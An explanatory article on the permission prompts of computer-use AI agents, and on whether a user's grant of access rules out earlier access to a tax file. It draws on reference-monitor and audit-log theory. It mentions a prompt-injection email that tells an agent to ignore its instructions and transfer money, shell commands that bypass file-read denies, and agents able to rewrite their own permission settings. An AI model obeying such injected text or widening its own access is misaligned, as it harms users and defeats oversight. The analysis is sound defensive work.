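# Permission prompts for AI agents on personal computers, and whether a grant of access rules out earlier access

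## How agents reach data on a personal computer

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that carries out the model's requests to read files, run commands or operate applications. Some agents are also capable of computer use, meaning they can operate applications through the screen, pointer and keyboard, as a person would. Anthropic added computer use to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work, on the Mac in March 2026 and on Windows in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). OpenAI added it to Codex, its desktop agent, in April 2026.

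These agents show a prompt before they use an application, and the user allows or refuses the request. Allowing it creates a grant, which is permission for a stated kind of access, given at a definite time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with systems that researchers have proposed and found that designs differ considerably between products.

Suppose an agent has been working on a folder of invoices since 13:00, and at 14:05 the user approves its request to use a spreadsheet application. The user keeps a tax file in that application, with income, bank details and a tax number, and wonders after clicking "Allow" whether the agent had already read it. The request at 14:05 implies that the agent had no earlier access only if the grant governs every route to the file, and the prompt doesn't show how many routes there are or which ones the grant governs.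 If other routes were open, earlier access isn't ruled out, but showing that it happened requires separate evidence.

### The routes to the tax file

A model can act on a computer only through tools. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code's permissions describes these as specific actions that the model may perform on a system, such as reading a file or running a terminal command. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the context, which is the text and images the model receives when it produces its next output. This cycle often repeats dozens of times in a task.

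The tax file is stored on the disk, and the spreadsheet application is only one of the programs that can open it. With a file-reading tool, the model names the file and the program returns its contents. A shell command, the kind of typed instruction that a person would enter in a terminal, can also search, unpack or convert a whole folder of files at once. Neither opens a window. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that check whether a desktop task was done properly, includes a trace in which the agent needed a list of names from a spreadsheet, but the software library normally used for such files was missing. An .xlsx file is a ZIP archive of XML text files, so the agent read the table directly from the archive. It did not use a spreadsheet application, so nothing would have triggered a prompt about spreadsheet applications.

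An agent that takes screenshots can read whatever is on display without opening a file. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, captures the entire screen at every step. If a user asks an agent to work on invoices and leaves a tax sheet open beside them, a screenshot could include a few rows of the tax sheet. *CAPED* (2026), which studies agents on phones, uses the term "incidental visual privacy exposure" for cases where screenshots capture sensitive content unrelated to the task. Some products reduce this exposure by hiding other applications while the agent works.

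The accessibility tree is a text description of an application's windows that macOS offers to screen readers, which read the screen aloud for blind users. Each button, label or text field is a node in the tree. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) prints one node, which gives a button's name ("Upvote"), its position and size, and the ways of pressing it. Apple's older developer documentation describes how an assistive program requests an attribute of a node and receives its value. Nothing in this exchange requires the program to be a screen reader. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, Codex relies mainly on this tree and loads a window's contents from it as context for the model.

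For the tax file, the tree matters because it can hold more than the screen shows. With OpenAI's Appshots feature, a user sends the frontmost window to Codex. OpenAI's *Appshots* says that the captured text can include text "outside the visible scroll area", so a user who saw twenty rows may have shared two hundred. This varies by application. With Google Sheets, OpenAI says, Codex may receive only the visible screenshot. The tree also gives the exact text where an image may be hard to read. The agent in the *Interactive Reward Agent* trace could already make out four email addresses in a picture of a message window, but it still read the tree to get every character right.

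The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, from any application. If the user had copied an account number from the tax spreadsheet at 13:50, a program that reads the clipboard would get the number without opening the spreadsheet. Claude Code's prompt lists clipboard access as an extra permission, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*.

There may also be a copy online. An agent can fetch it without using the copy on the disk if it has a connector, which links it to an account such as Google Drive or Microsoft 365. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude uses a connector if one exists, then the browser, and the screen last. An agent that follows this order may ask for access to the spreadsheet application only after it has looked elsewhere, so a prompt at 14:05 is poor evidence that the agent was just starting to look.

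The last route is memory from an earlier session. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a setting that carries context from earlier conversations into later work. Computer History, a newer option on the Mac, records what the user does in selected applications, even when no agent is working there. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* found that it wrote a summary every ten minutes, including the names of open files and of a person the reviewer had messaged, and that ChatGPT and Codex later used these summaries as context. If someone did their taxes on Monday with the feature on, an agent could already have access to a note about those taxes at the start of Tuesday's session.

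The user's request does not establish which routes the agent took, either. The agent may also have acted on a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. A line hidden in one of the invoices could similarly lead the agent to look for tax documents.

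### The layers of permission

Several permissions stand across these routes, and different programs enforce them.

The operating system enforces system permissions. On a Mac, the relevant ones are Screen Recording, which lets the agent's program capture images of windows, and Accessibility, which lets it read the text of windows and operate their controls. When a program first tries to control the Mac through Accessibility, macOS shows an alert, and the user has to switch the permission on in the system settings. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that this permission also gives the program access to contacts, calendar "and other information". The user normally grants both permissions once, during set-up, which in the tax-file case may have been weeks before 14:05.

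The prompt at 14:05 is an app approval. The agent's own program displays it, and the same program has to keep the agent out of applications the user has not approved. OpenAI's *Computer Use* states that app approvals are separate from macOS permissions. The macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications in general, and the approvals determine which ones. It also states that file reads and shell commands follow other settings. Approving the spreadsheet application therefore does not change the rules for the tax file on the disk. Approving a different application may matter more for file access. When Claude Code asks to use Finder, the Mac's file browser, the prompt includes the warning "Can read or write any file".

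The agent's program also enforces approval of individual tool calls. Before some actions, it pauses, shows the user what is about to happen and waits for a decision. The product's rules determine which actions need approval, and reading often doesn't. In Anthropic's table of approvals for Claude Code, for example, shell commands and file edits need approval, but file reads do not. In some modes, a model reviews the action and decides in the user's place.

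Folder trust is a one-time confirmation that an agent may work in a given folder. The agent's program asks for this confirmation and applies it. If the user trusted the whole Documents folder at 13:00, and it contains the tax file as well as the subfolder of invoices, the agent gained access to the tax file an hour before the spreadsheet prompt. Refusing trust does not always prevent reading, because a program can open an untrusted folder in read-only mode.

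Some programs add a sandbox, which confines a program to specified files, network addresses and operations. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes sandbox profiles that set what local commands can read or write and which destinations they can reach. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and users tend to overestimate what it covers. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake with Claude Code is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Anthropic says computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications.

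None of these layers on the Mac protects the online copy. The storage service decides what a connected account may read, and the agent's developer decides when the agent may use the connection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers the second decision. "App" there means a connected account rather than an application on the user's computer.

Grants also differ in how long they last. A session permission ends with the current session or after a set time, while a standing permission lasts across sessions until the user withdraws it. In a product with session permissions, the same prompt appears in every new session. The prompt at 14:05 would then mark only the first request in this session, and the user may have approved the same spreadsheet application in earlier ones.

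### Four meanings of "touched"

A user who asks "Did the agent touch my tax file?" may be asking whether the program could read the file, whether it did read it, whether the content entered the model's context, or whether the content went to the developer's servers or stayed in storage somewhere. People switch between these meanings, including when they argue about whether a product behaved properly.

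The clearest difference is between what a program could read and what it did read. A program with access to the Documents folder could have opened the tax file at any moment since 13:00, but it may have opened only invoices.

The program usually processes what it reads before passing it to the model, and the loss can be large. Claude Code shrinks every screenshot first. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, a 3456 by 2234 pixel image is reduced to roughly 1372 by 887, about a sixth as many pixels, which may make small figures in a spreadsheet illegible. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark on Ubuntu and Windows, reported that a full accessibility tree usually ran to more than a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so its program filtered the tree before passing it on. The research system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* deliberately withholds content. Its program has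 the full screen but gives the model a masked version, and the model handles some values only by variable name, without receiving the values themselves.

Content that enters the context has normally also left the computer, because the models behind these products run on their developers' servers. Anthropic says that in Cowork, its servers process any local file that Claude opens through the desktop application. If a model ran on the user's own machine, content could enter the context without leaving the computer.

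The table applies the four meanings to five things that might have happened before 14:05, assuming the model runs on the developer's servers.

| Before 14:05 | Could the program read it? | Did the program read it? | What entered the model's context? | What was sent or kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user trusted the folder; the agent opened only invoices | Yes | No | At most the file's name, from a folder listing | At most the name |
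| A script added up one column of the tax file | Yes | Yes, the file | The total | The total |
| A screenshot of the invoices caught part of the tax sheet | Yes, whatever was on display | Yes, the visible rows, without opening the file | Those rows, as far as they stayed legible | The image |
| The program masked the tax figures in that screenshot | Yes | Yes | The image without the figures | No figures, if the masking ran on the computer |
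| Computer History turned Monday's activity into a summary that Tuesday's session used | Yes, on Monday | Yes, on Monday | The recorded events, when a model wrote the summary; the summary itself on Tuesday | The events, sent for processing and held on the Mac for up to 48 hours; the summary, kept on the Mac and sent with Tuesday's request |

If an agent takes a screenshot while the user has a tax file open, it gets the figures on screen, but the file's last-opened time reflects only the user's own visit. If the agent instead runs a script that reads the whole file and passes the model only one number, a record that the file was opened would overstate what the model received.

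Data can also be sent to a server without being kept there. Chronicle, a research preview that OpenAI has since replaced with Computer History, took pictures of the screen and turned them into written memories. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the pictures went to OpenAI's servers for processing and were not kept there unless the law required it. On the Mac, the program deleted pictures older than six hours while it was running, but the memories remained as unencrypted text files. Computer History records clicks, typing and switches between applications instead of pictures. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that these records also go to OpenAI's servers, which turn them into memories and do not retain them, and that the Mac holds the records for up to 48 hours. The memory files stay until the user deletes them. A week later, a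 user could therefore find a memory that mentions a tax file but no record of the events it was based on.

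## What must be true for a grant to rule out earlier access

The user in the tax-file case wants to use one event, the prompt at 14:05, to draw a conclusion about everything the agent did before it. In the 1970s, security researchers worked out most of what this requires for shared mainframes. The situation is similar because a program runs on someone's behalf, and some mechanism has to block it from reading data until it has permission.

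### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed that one of the users was malicious and could run any program he liked. Keeping outsiders away doesn't stop someone with a legitimate account, so the defence has to control what each program can reach while it runs. An agent is in much the same position, even if nobody considers it hostile, because the user has already given it access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumptions about how it will behave.

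Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the tax-file case, the cell for the agent and the tax file should be empty until 14:05. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

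Without the size requirement, nobody can know whether the mechanism meets the other two. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check off. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, and nobody could test all of that. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. By that rule, a shell that can read the tax file without a check is part of whatever protects that file.

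Failing to break in does not prove that access was blocked. Anderson concluded that when a "tiger team", a group of testers who attack a system to find its flaws, fails, the system's security is unknown. A user who tells the agent to open the tax file and sees it refuse has tested only one of the ways the agent might reach that file.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access by every route. It applies during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it depends on reliably identifying who makes each request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

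Remembered checks matter for agents because users don't want to answer the same prompt repeatedly. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a research system that checks an agent's requests to the operating system, stores each of its reviewing model's decisions for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one resource to the one above it and everything under that. Suppose an agent under such a system got permission for one invoice at 13:10, and the model extended it to the whole Documents folder. From then on, the agent could open the tax file, although no decision had mentioned that file.

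Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, access is closed until a permission explicitly opens it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets a permission that someone needs, a legitimate request fails and the person complains. If the designer instead lists what to forbid and leaves something out, the access goes through and probably nobody notices. So if nobody has approved access to the tax file, the file is closed under the first design and open under the second.

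### Deriving the inference

Suppose the user grants access at time t. "No access before t" follows if three conditions held from the time when the agent and the file were first on the same computer:

1. Every route to the data was closed by default.
2. No grant before t had opened any route.
3. The agent could not reach the data without passing the check, and could not alter the check or its rules.

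Under these conditions, the agent could not have read the data at any time s before t. It could not skip the check, and because the route was closed by default and the rules were intact, the check would have allowed a read at s only if a grant before s had opened the route. No grant before t had opened any route, so no grant before s had either.

The argument depends on the three conditions, and the grant only supplies the value of t. A user who knew that all three held could have concluded at 13:59, before any prompt appeared, that the agent had not yet read the file. If any condition fails, the argument no longer rules out earlier access, but that does not mean the agent read anything.

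Each condition can easily fail in the tax-file case. The first fails because Claude Code can read files without approval. The second fails if the folder trust granted at 13:00 covered the tax file. The user may not remember that as a grant for the file, since nothing on the screen mentioned taxes.

Grants can also be indirect. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could access file X in any way. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, could change the list, could change who may change it, and so on. An agent that can edit its own permission settings may similarly be able to give itself access. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three command-line agents could write to their own settings files in their most permissive mode, though the test did not establish that the agents then adopted the new settings.

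*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the standard example of how an agent can skip a permission check. A rule that denies Claude Code's file-reading tool access to a folder of keys does not stop a shell command from printing a file in that folder. The slides also warn against checking a file by its name alone, because a link inside an allowed folder can lead to a payroll file somewhere else. In the same way, a forgotten link in the invoices folder could lead an agent to the tax file.

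A grant at 14:05 rules out earlier access to data only if every other route to that data was closed. Suppose the user had closed every route except the clipboard, which still held the account number copied at 13:50. The agent could then have had that number at 13:51. The user could still conclude that the agent had no earlier access to their income, which was never on the clipboard, but not that "the agent had no access to anything in my tax file before 14:05".

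The user could meet these conditions by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and screen, and putting only the invoices inside. If the clipboard, online accounts and memory were disconnected and the isolation had no flaw, the agent could not reach the tax file until the user copied it into the machine at 14:05, so the grant would rule out earlier access. *Kairos* (2026) relies on the same idea. Its monitor covers every channel because the isolation around the agent exposes no others, whereas a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools detects only the actions that the agent declares.

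### What the prompt is worth as evidence

Most users can't establish these conditions and have to weigh evidence instead. Let E stand for earlier access. Bayes' rule gives the probability of E after an observation:

P(E | observation) = P(observation | E) × P(E) / P(observation)

Here P(observation) is the total chance of the observation, counting the cases where E is true and where it is false. If the observation is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't change the probability of E. The table starts from a 10% probability that the agent had read the tax file before 14:05. This and the table's other inputs are invented for illustration.

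| What the user observes | Chance of this if the agent had read the file | Chance of this if it had not | Probability of earlier access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that appears whether or not the agent used another route | The same | The same | 10% |
| A prompt that would not appear if an earlier approval were still in force | 70% | 100% | 7.2% |
| A prompt that is more likely after the agent has looked elsewhere | 60% | 30% | 18.2% |
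| No read in a record that catches 80% of reads | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |
| No read in a record that catches every read | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the simplest case, the prompt is about the spreadsheet application and appears regardless of what happened on the other routes. The user's estimate of the chance of earlier access therefore stays at 10% after the prompt.

A real prompt may be slight evidence for or against earlier access. If the product remembers approvals, a prompt means that no approval for this application is currently in force. This rules out the cases in which the agent had read the file through the application under such an approval, which are three in ten of the cases of earlier access under the table's assumptions. But if the agent turns to the screen only after trying connectors and the browser, the prompt makes earlier access more likely. A user who doesn't know how the product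 behaves can't tell which effect is larger.

A record of reads is much stronger evidence. If it catches 80% of reads and never logs a read that didn't happen, there is a 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 chance that the agent read the file and the record missed it, and a 0.90 chance that the agent did not read the file and the record correctly shows no read. A record that shows no read therefore lowers the probability of earlier access from 10% to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%.

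The 80% catch rate may not hold in a particular case, because a record's misses may not be random. If a record catches every use of the file tool but no screenshots, and the agent mostly worked through screenshots, the record's catch rate in that case may be close to zero. Adding a second record that also catches 80% would bring the figure down to about 0.4% if the two records' gaps are unrelated, but it would add nothing if both miss only screenshots.

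### Enforcing the rule and proving it afterwards

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can base its decisions on the steps so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every breach happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning roughly that some bad thing never happens. They include limits on who may access what and, as Basin and colleagues (2012) point out, access rules that depend on what happened earlier in the run.

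"No read before consent" is a rule of that kind. In any run of the agent, if step i reads the tax file, then some earlier step j must be the user's consent. Schneider's own example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which he draws as a small automaton with two states. It takes only a small change to adapt it:

- The monitor starts in the state "no consent". Any step other than a read or a consent leaves it there.
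- A consent moves it to the state "consent given", where it allows reads.
- If the agent attempts a read in the state "no consent", the monitor has no permitted move, so it stops the agent before the read happens.

The monitor only has to record whether the user has consented. The hard part is defining a read. In his own example, Schneider says there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the designer has to find them all. If the designer defines a read as "operating the spreadsheet application", the monitor can work flawlessly and still enforce a different rule from the one the user has in mind.

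Several programs can split the job of watching every route. Schneider shows that monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules together, so one could watch the disk, another the screen and another the online account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the same arrangement for agents, as long as the checkpoints together examine every relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

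The rule covers only what the agent reads, so an agent that has never opened the tax file might still guess the user's income from the invoices. Schneider shows that this kind of monitor cannot enforce exactly the rule that no information flows from one place to another, because whether information flows depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as one that also keeps the agent away from the invoices.

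Suppose that nothing enforced the rule, and at 18:00 the user wants to know whether the agent kept to it anyway. To prove a breach, the user needs only one authentic log entry for a read at 13:20 and a full list of grants with none that covers it. Proving that there was no breach is harder, because the user needs a complete record of every step on every route before 14:05.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a version of this asymmetry. Signatures and hash chains expose later changes to a log, but they cannot establish that the party who supplied it recorded everything. If that party leaves out a forbidden read, the remaining entries are unchanged and their signatures still check out. Supporting the claim that no breach occurred requires independent records that would reveal any breach.

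*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) handles incomplete logs by allowing a fact to be true, false or unknown. In one kind of gap it describes, the log has no record that some past state existed. If the log has nothing about the tax file between 13:00 and 14:05, "the agent read the tax file" is unknown until someone establishes that the log would have recorded any read.

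Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of intrusions could replace stronger protection. They compared such a record to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will find out. They thought computer systems rarely used this approach because breaking in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase any traces in the records. Reading the tax file doesn't change its contents, so the contents can't show whether anyone has read it.

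### Why withdrawing a grant does not undo a read

The user may withdraw the approval at 14:10. In the systems that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, removing someone from a file's access list blocks that person's future attempts to use the file. Even this can take effect late, because a processor may, for speed, copy the permission into a register at the first use, and changing the list does not affect copies already loaded.

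Controlling information after its release is even harder. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "putting strings on information", and give the example of someone who shares income details with a tax adviser and wants to prevent the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems could do this in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

An agent may also keep copies that the user doesn't think of. In experiments by Li and colleagues, content an agent fetched for a task remained in the session transcript in all 15 runs. Deleting a memory file did not remove a note either, because the transcript already contained its text. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the content has also left the computer. *Kairos* can hold a change to stored data in a staging area and discard it later, but an action that affects an outside party is irreversible as soon as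 the agent takes it.

The timing of the check matters more for reading than for many other actions. *AgentBouncer* intercepts a request before the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries it out, so a denied operation never takes effect. A program that reacts afterwards may still help with a deletion, since the user can restore the file from a backup. But if the program detects a read one second late, the agent may already have the file's contents.

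If the agent read the tax file at 13:20, the run broke the rule at that step, and under Schneider's definition nothing that happens later, including the user's consent, can make the run compliant. The click at 14:05 permits reads from then on, and the withdrawal at 14:10 can stop further reads. Deleting the transcript may keep the figures out of later sessions, but the agent will still have read them at 13:20.

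## What developers say their permission prompts cover

Most users can't inspect the code that controls an agent's access to their files. They can read the developer's documentation, which describes how the product should behave, including which applications need approval, how long an approval lasts and which permissions come first. Developers revise these texts often, so a user asking about a past date needs the version that applied then. The rules for Claude below date from October and November 2026, those for OpenClaw from November, and those for Codex from May and June. The Windows documents date from October 2025 to October 2026.

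### Claude

Computer use in Claude is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation for the desktop application (10 November 2026), a Mac user turns on a switch, which takes effect only after the user grants the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. On Windows, turning on the switch completes the set-up. After set-up, Claude asks for permission the first time it needs an application in a session, and the user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny".

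One prompt can cover several applications. According to Anthropic's page of 23 October, the command-line prompt lists those applications and gives the number of others that the program will hide. A user who allowed three applications at once in an earlier session may not remember that a spreadsheet application was one of them.

A session is a conversation and can outlast the task that led to the approval. Dispatch, a continuing conversation to which users can send tasks from a phone, can open a Claude Code session on its own. In those sessions, app approvals expire after only 30 minutes and Claude asks again, so the prompt at 14:05 could be a renewal of an approval from 13:30.

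Claude may still have access to what it learned under an approval after the approval ends. In the desktop application, Claude can read about what it did in the user's other Claude Code sessions. By default it sees the 20 most recently active ones. If Claude worked on a tax spreadsheet on Monday, a new session on Tuesday would need a new approval for the spreadsheet application, but Claude might be able to get some of the figures from Monday's conversation. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the other session Claude can read.

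Each approval comes with a level of control that depends on the type of application, and the user can't change that level. Browsers and trading platforms are view-only, terminals and programming editors are click-only, and everything else gets full control. These levels limit what Claude can do in an application, but Claude can still see the application's contents. For example, view-only access to a browser is enough to read a tax sheet open in Google Sheets.

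Anthropic's pages disagree about trading applications. Under the view-only rule on its command-line page, a user could approve a brokerage application and Claude could read the balance. Its help page for Cowork, dated 14 November, lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications among those "blocked by default", so Claude could not use one at all unless someone lifted the block. Anthropic may have tightened the rule in the three weeks between the two page versions, or it may mean that an unblocked application becomes view-only. A difference between the products is less likely, because the command-line and desktop versions share a computer-use engine. A desktop user can avoid the uncertainty by adding the application to the denied list, which makes Claude's requests for it fail without a prompt. The command-line version had no such list in October.

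The pages also differ on what Claude can see. Anthropic warns on the help page that Claude can see "any information visible on your screen or those apps", meaning the applications the user has approved, and advises users to close sensitive files first. The developer pages describe a narrower view. When Claude starts controlling the screen, its program hides the other visible applications, and normally restores them when Claude finishes. On the command line, the terminal window stays visible, but the program leaves it out of screenshots. These accounts are compatible as long as the program hides the other windows, since hidden windows don't appear in screenshots.

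In background mode, however, which is the default on macOS 15 and later, the program doesn't hide other windows. Claude works in its own windows while the user carries on, so the tax sheet could stay on screen all afternoon. Claude would see it if screenshots cover the whole display rather than only the approved windows, and Anthropic doesn't state which they cover. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and Chrome may open even though the user never approved it. Anthropic says it can't stop the link from opening but can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window. That suggests the program can leave unapproved windows out of what the model receives, but the broader warning on the same page is a reason not to rely on this.

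The email example also shows that, with no sandbox between Claude and the applications, actions in an approved application can reach others. Anthropic likewise cautions that Claude may affect denied applications indirectly through an allowed one. An email program that can preview spreadsheets might therefore show Claude an attached copy of the tax file while the spreadsheet application remained unapproved.

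An online copy falls under separate browser rules. The desktop application has a built-in browser that starts without the user's saved logins, so Claude normally couldn't open a private Google Sheet there until the user signed in. The first time Claude acts on an outside site, the user can allow it once, allow it always or refuse. The Claude in Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, where their accounts are already signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude doesn't stop to ask and no automatic check reviews its actions. In that mode, the user might see no prompt before Claude reads the online copy.

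Anthropic also restricts what Claude can keep in memory. Claude never saves financial account numbers or government ID numbers, so it probably wouldn't save the bank details and tax number in the example file. Anthropic's list of exclusions does not include income.

### Codex

OpenAI's documentation for computer use in Codex, dated 26 May 2026, describes the same two stages on the Mac, with system permissions first and then an approval for each application. A version from 7 June keeps these rules. OpenAI says Codex can see and act "only in the apps you allow", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes about what the second stage controls. If the program works as described, Codex would not see a tax spreadsheet in an unapproved app, even with its window open beside the invoices. The limit applies only to computer use, so Codex could still read the tax file with a shell command if its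 other settings allowed that.

The user can create a standing permission by choosing "Always allow", and can later remove the application from the list of allowed applications in Codex's settings. A prompt at 14:05 doesn't rule out an earlier standing permission, since the user may have put the spreadsheet application on the list in April and removed it in May. OpenAI doesn't state how long an approval lasts without "Always allow".

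An approval can also cover more than the document the user had in mind. OpenAI tells users to treat files opened in the approved application as material that Codex may process. Suppose the user approved the spreadsheet application last week so that Codex could update a list of invoices. If the tax file was open there too, the approval also covered that file.

OpenAI bars Codex altogether from operating terminal applications or its own window, because doing so could let it get around its security rules. Claude can click in a terminal if the user approves it. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. The limit on approving prompts is relevant to the condition that an agent must not be able to change the rules that restrict it, because if Codex could press "Allow" for itself, a grant in the settings would no longer show that the user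 had decided anything.

In May 2026, OpenAI made it possible for Codex to work while the Mac is locked. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that users can send a task from their phone and have Codex operate applications they have allowed. The user has to turn this feature on separately, and Codex then installs a component that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process. When a task needs an application, Codex checks that the request belongs to an active and trusted task, unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display. If it detects keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again and doesn't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. The detailed description appears in OpenAI's text of 26 May but not in its version of 7 June, though this omission doesn't establish that OpenAI withdrew the feature.

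With this feature on, a locked screen is no longer good evidence that nobody was using the applications while the user was at lunch from 13:15 to 13:45. The covered displays would also keep a passer-by from noticing any activity.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its *macOS permissions* document (24 November 2026 version) separates the permissions macOS gives the program from OpenClaw's own switches and from the approval of the agent's tool calls. Turning on a switch such as Computer Control opens a confirmation window with "Cancel" selected by default. The document describes no approval for individual applications. Once Computer Control and the macOS permissions are on, these rules do not distinguish between the invoices and the tax sheet.

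If a permission is missing, the agent's command stops and the user sees a card with a button for granting it. The agent waits for the user to confirm before it tries again. macOS treats Screen Recording, Accessibility and Event Posting (needed for sending clicks and keystrokes) as separate permissions, and according to OpenClaw, screenshots can work while clicks and typing fail. A card requesting Accessibility can therefore look like a first request for access even if the agent has been able to take screenshots for days.

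macOS can also ask for the same permission twice. It identifies a program by its digital signature, its identifier and its location on the disk, and treats the program as new if any of these changes. This mostly affects people who build OpenClaw themselves, because builds without a proper signature get a new identity each time and lose the permissions granted earlier. When OpenClaw requests a permission on their computers, it may therefore have had that permission before.

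macOS may also give the permission to a program that runs many others. OpenClaw warns against granting Accessibility to "node", the program that runs JavaScript code, because any package started through the same copy may inherit the permission. Claude Code on the command line raises a similar problem. When Screen Recording doesn't work, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal application is on the list in the Mac's settings. A user who allowed the terminal to record the screen last year, for some other tool, may have completed this step for Claude Code without knowing it.

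macOS may block terminal and background programs from reading the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders until the user allows it. OpenClaw advises granting that access to whichever program carries out the file operations. If that program is the terminal and it already has access to Documents, an agent working through it may not trigger a new prompt.

### From Screen Recording to the first app approval

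With Claude or Codex on a Mac, the grants in the tax-file case could come in this order:

1. Three weeks earlier, the user turns on computer use and grants Screen Recording and Accessibility.
2. At 13:00, the user starts a session and trusts the folder that contains the invoices.
3. At 14:05, the user approves the spreadsheet application in the agent's own prompt.

macOS isn't involved in the third step. Its permission belongs to the program that looks at the screen and doesn't depend on which application is on display. For the three weeks before the app approval, only the developer's code kept the program from capturing the tax sheet whenever it was open. On Windows, Anthropic describes no system permission at all for this purpose, so Claude's app approvals are the only documented limit on what it sees of the user's applications.

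Even if that code never fails, the program may capture more than the model receives. It could capture only the windows of approved applications, or capture the whole display and remove the unapproved windows before sending the picture to the model. In the second case, the program would have read the visible part of the tax sheet. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains which method its program uses.

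Removing the spreadsheet application from Codex's "Always allow" list doesn't turn off Screen Recording. When a Claude session ends, its approvals end too, but the macOS permissions stay on. To stop either program from capturing the screen at all, the user has to switch off Screen Recording for it in the Mac's settings.

### Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental feature in which the Copilot assistant operates applications and works with files. The agent has its own Windows account, so Windows can apply ordinary file permissions to it, much as it would to a second person with a login on the same computer. The agent works in an "agent workspace", with its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop.

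The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. It is then on for everyone who uses the computer, so the owner of the tax file may not be the person who turned it on.

In October 2025, Microsoft said that the agent would have access to folders such as Documents and Downloads. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated on 5 December, describes how the rule for file access changed during the preview. At first, once the feature was turned on, Windows gave any agent that needed files read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos without asking for further consent. From preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

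Someone who turned on the feature in November and installed the newer build in December would have first seen a consent prompt in December. The earlier build didn't require consent, so the agent could already have had access to the tax file for weeks. This is the clearest documented case of a first prompt that doesn't mark the start of access, though it doesn't show that any agent opened such a file.

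The setting applies to all six folders together. A user who chooses "Allow Always" so that an agent can tidy Downloads also gives it access to a tax file in Documents. The agent does not need this consent to reach applications installed for all users or folders that every signed-in user may open.

Microsoft has since added containers, which can confine agents from other developers too. It released Microsoft Execution Containers as an early preview in June 2026 (Microsoft, *Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026) and made them generally available in October, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that the agent needs, and the container blocks the rest. Microsoft's announcement of 7 October, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that the agent can't change this list to give itself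 more access. This design comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

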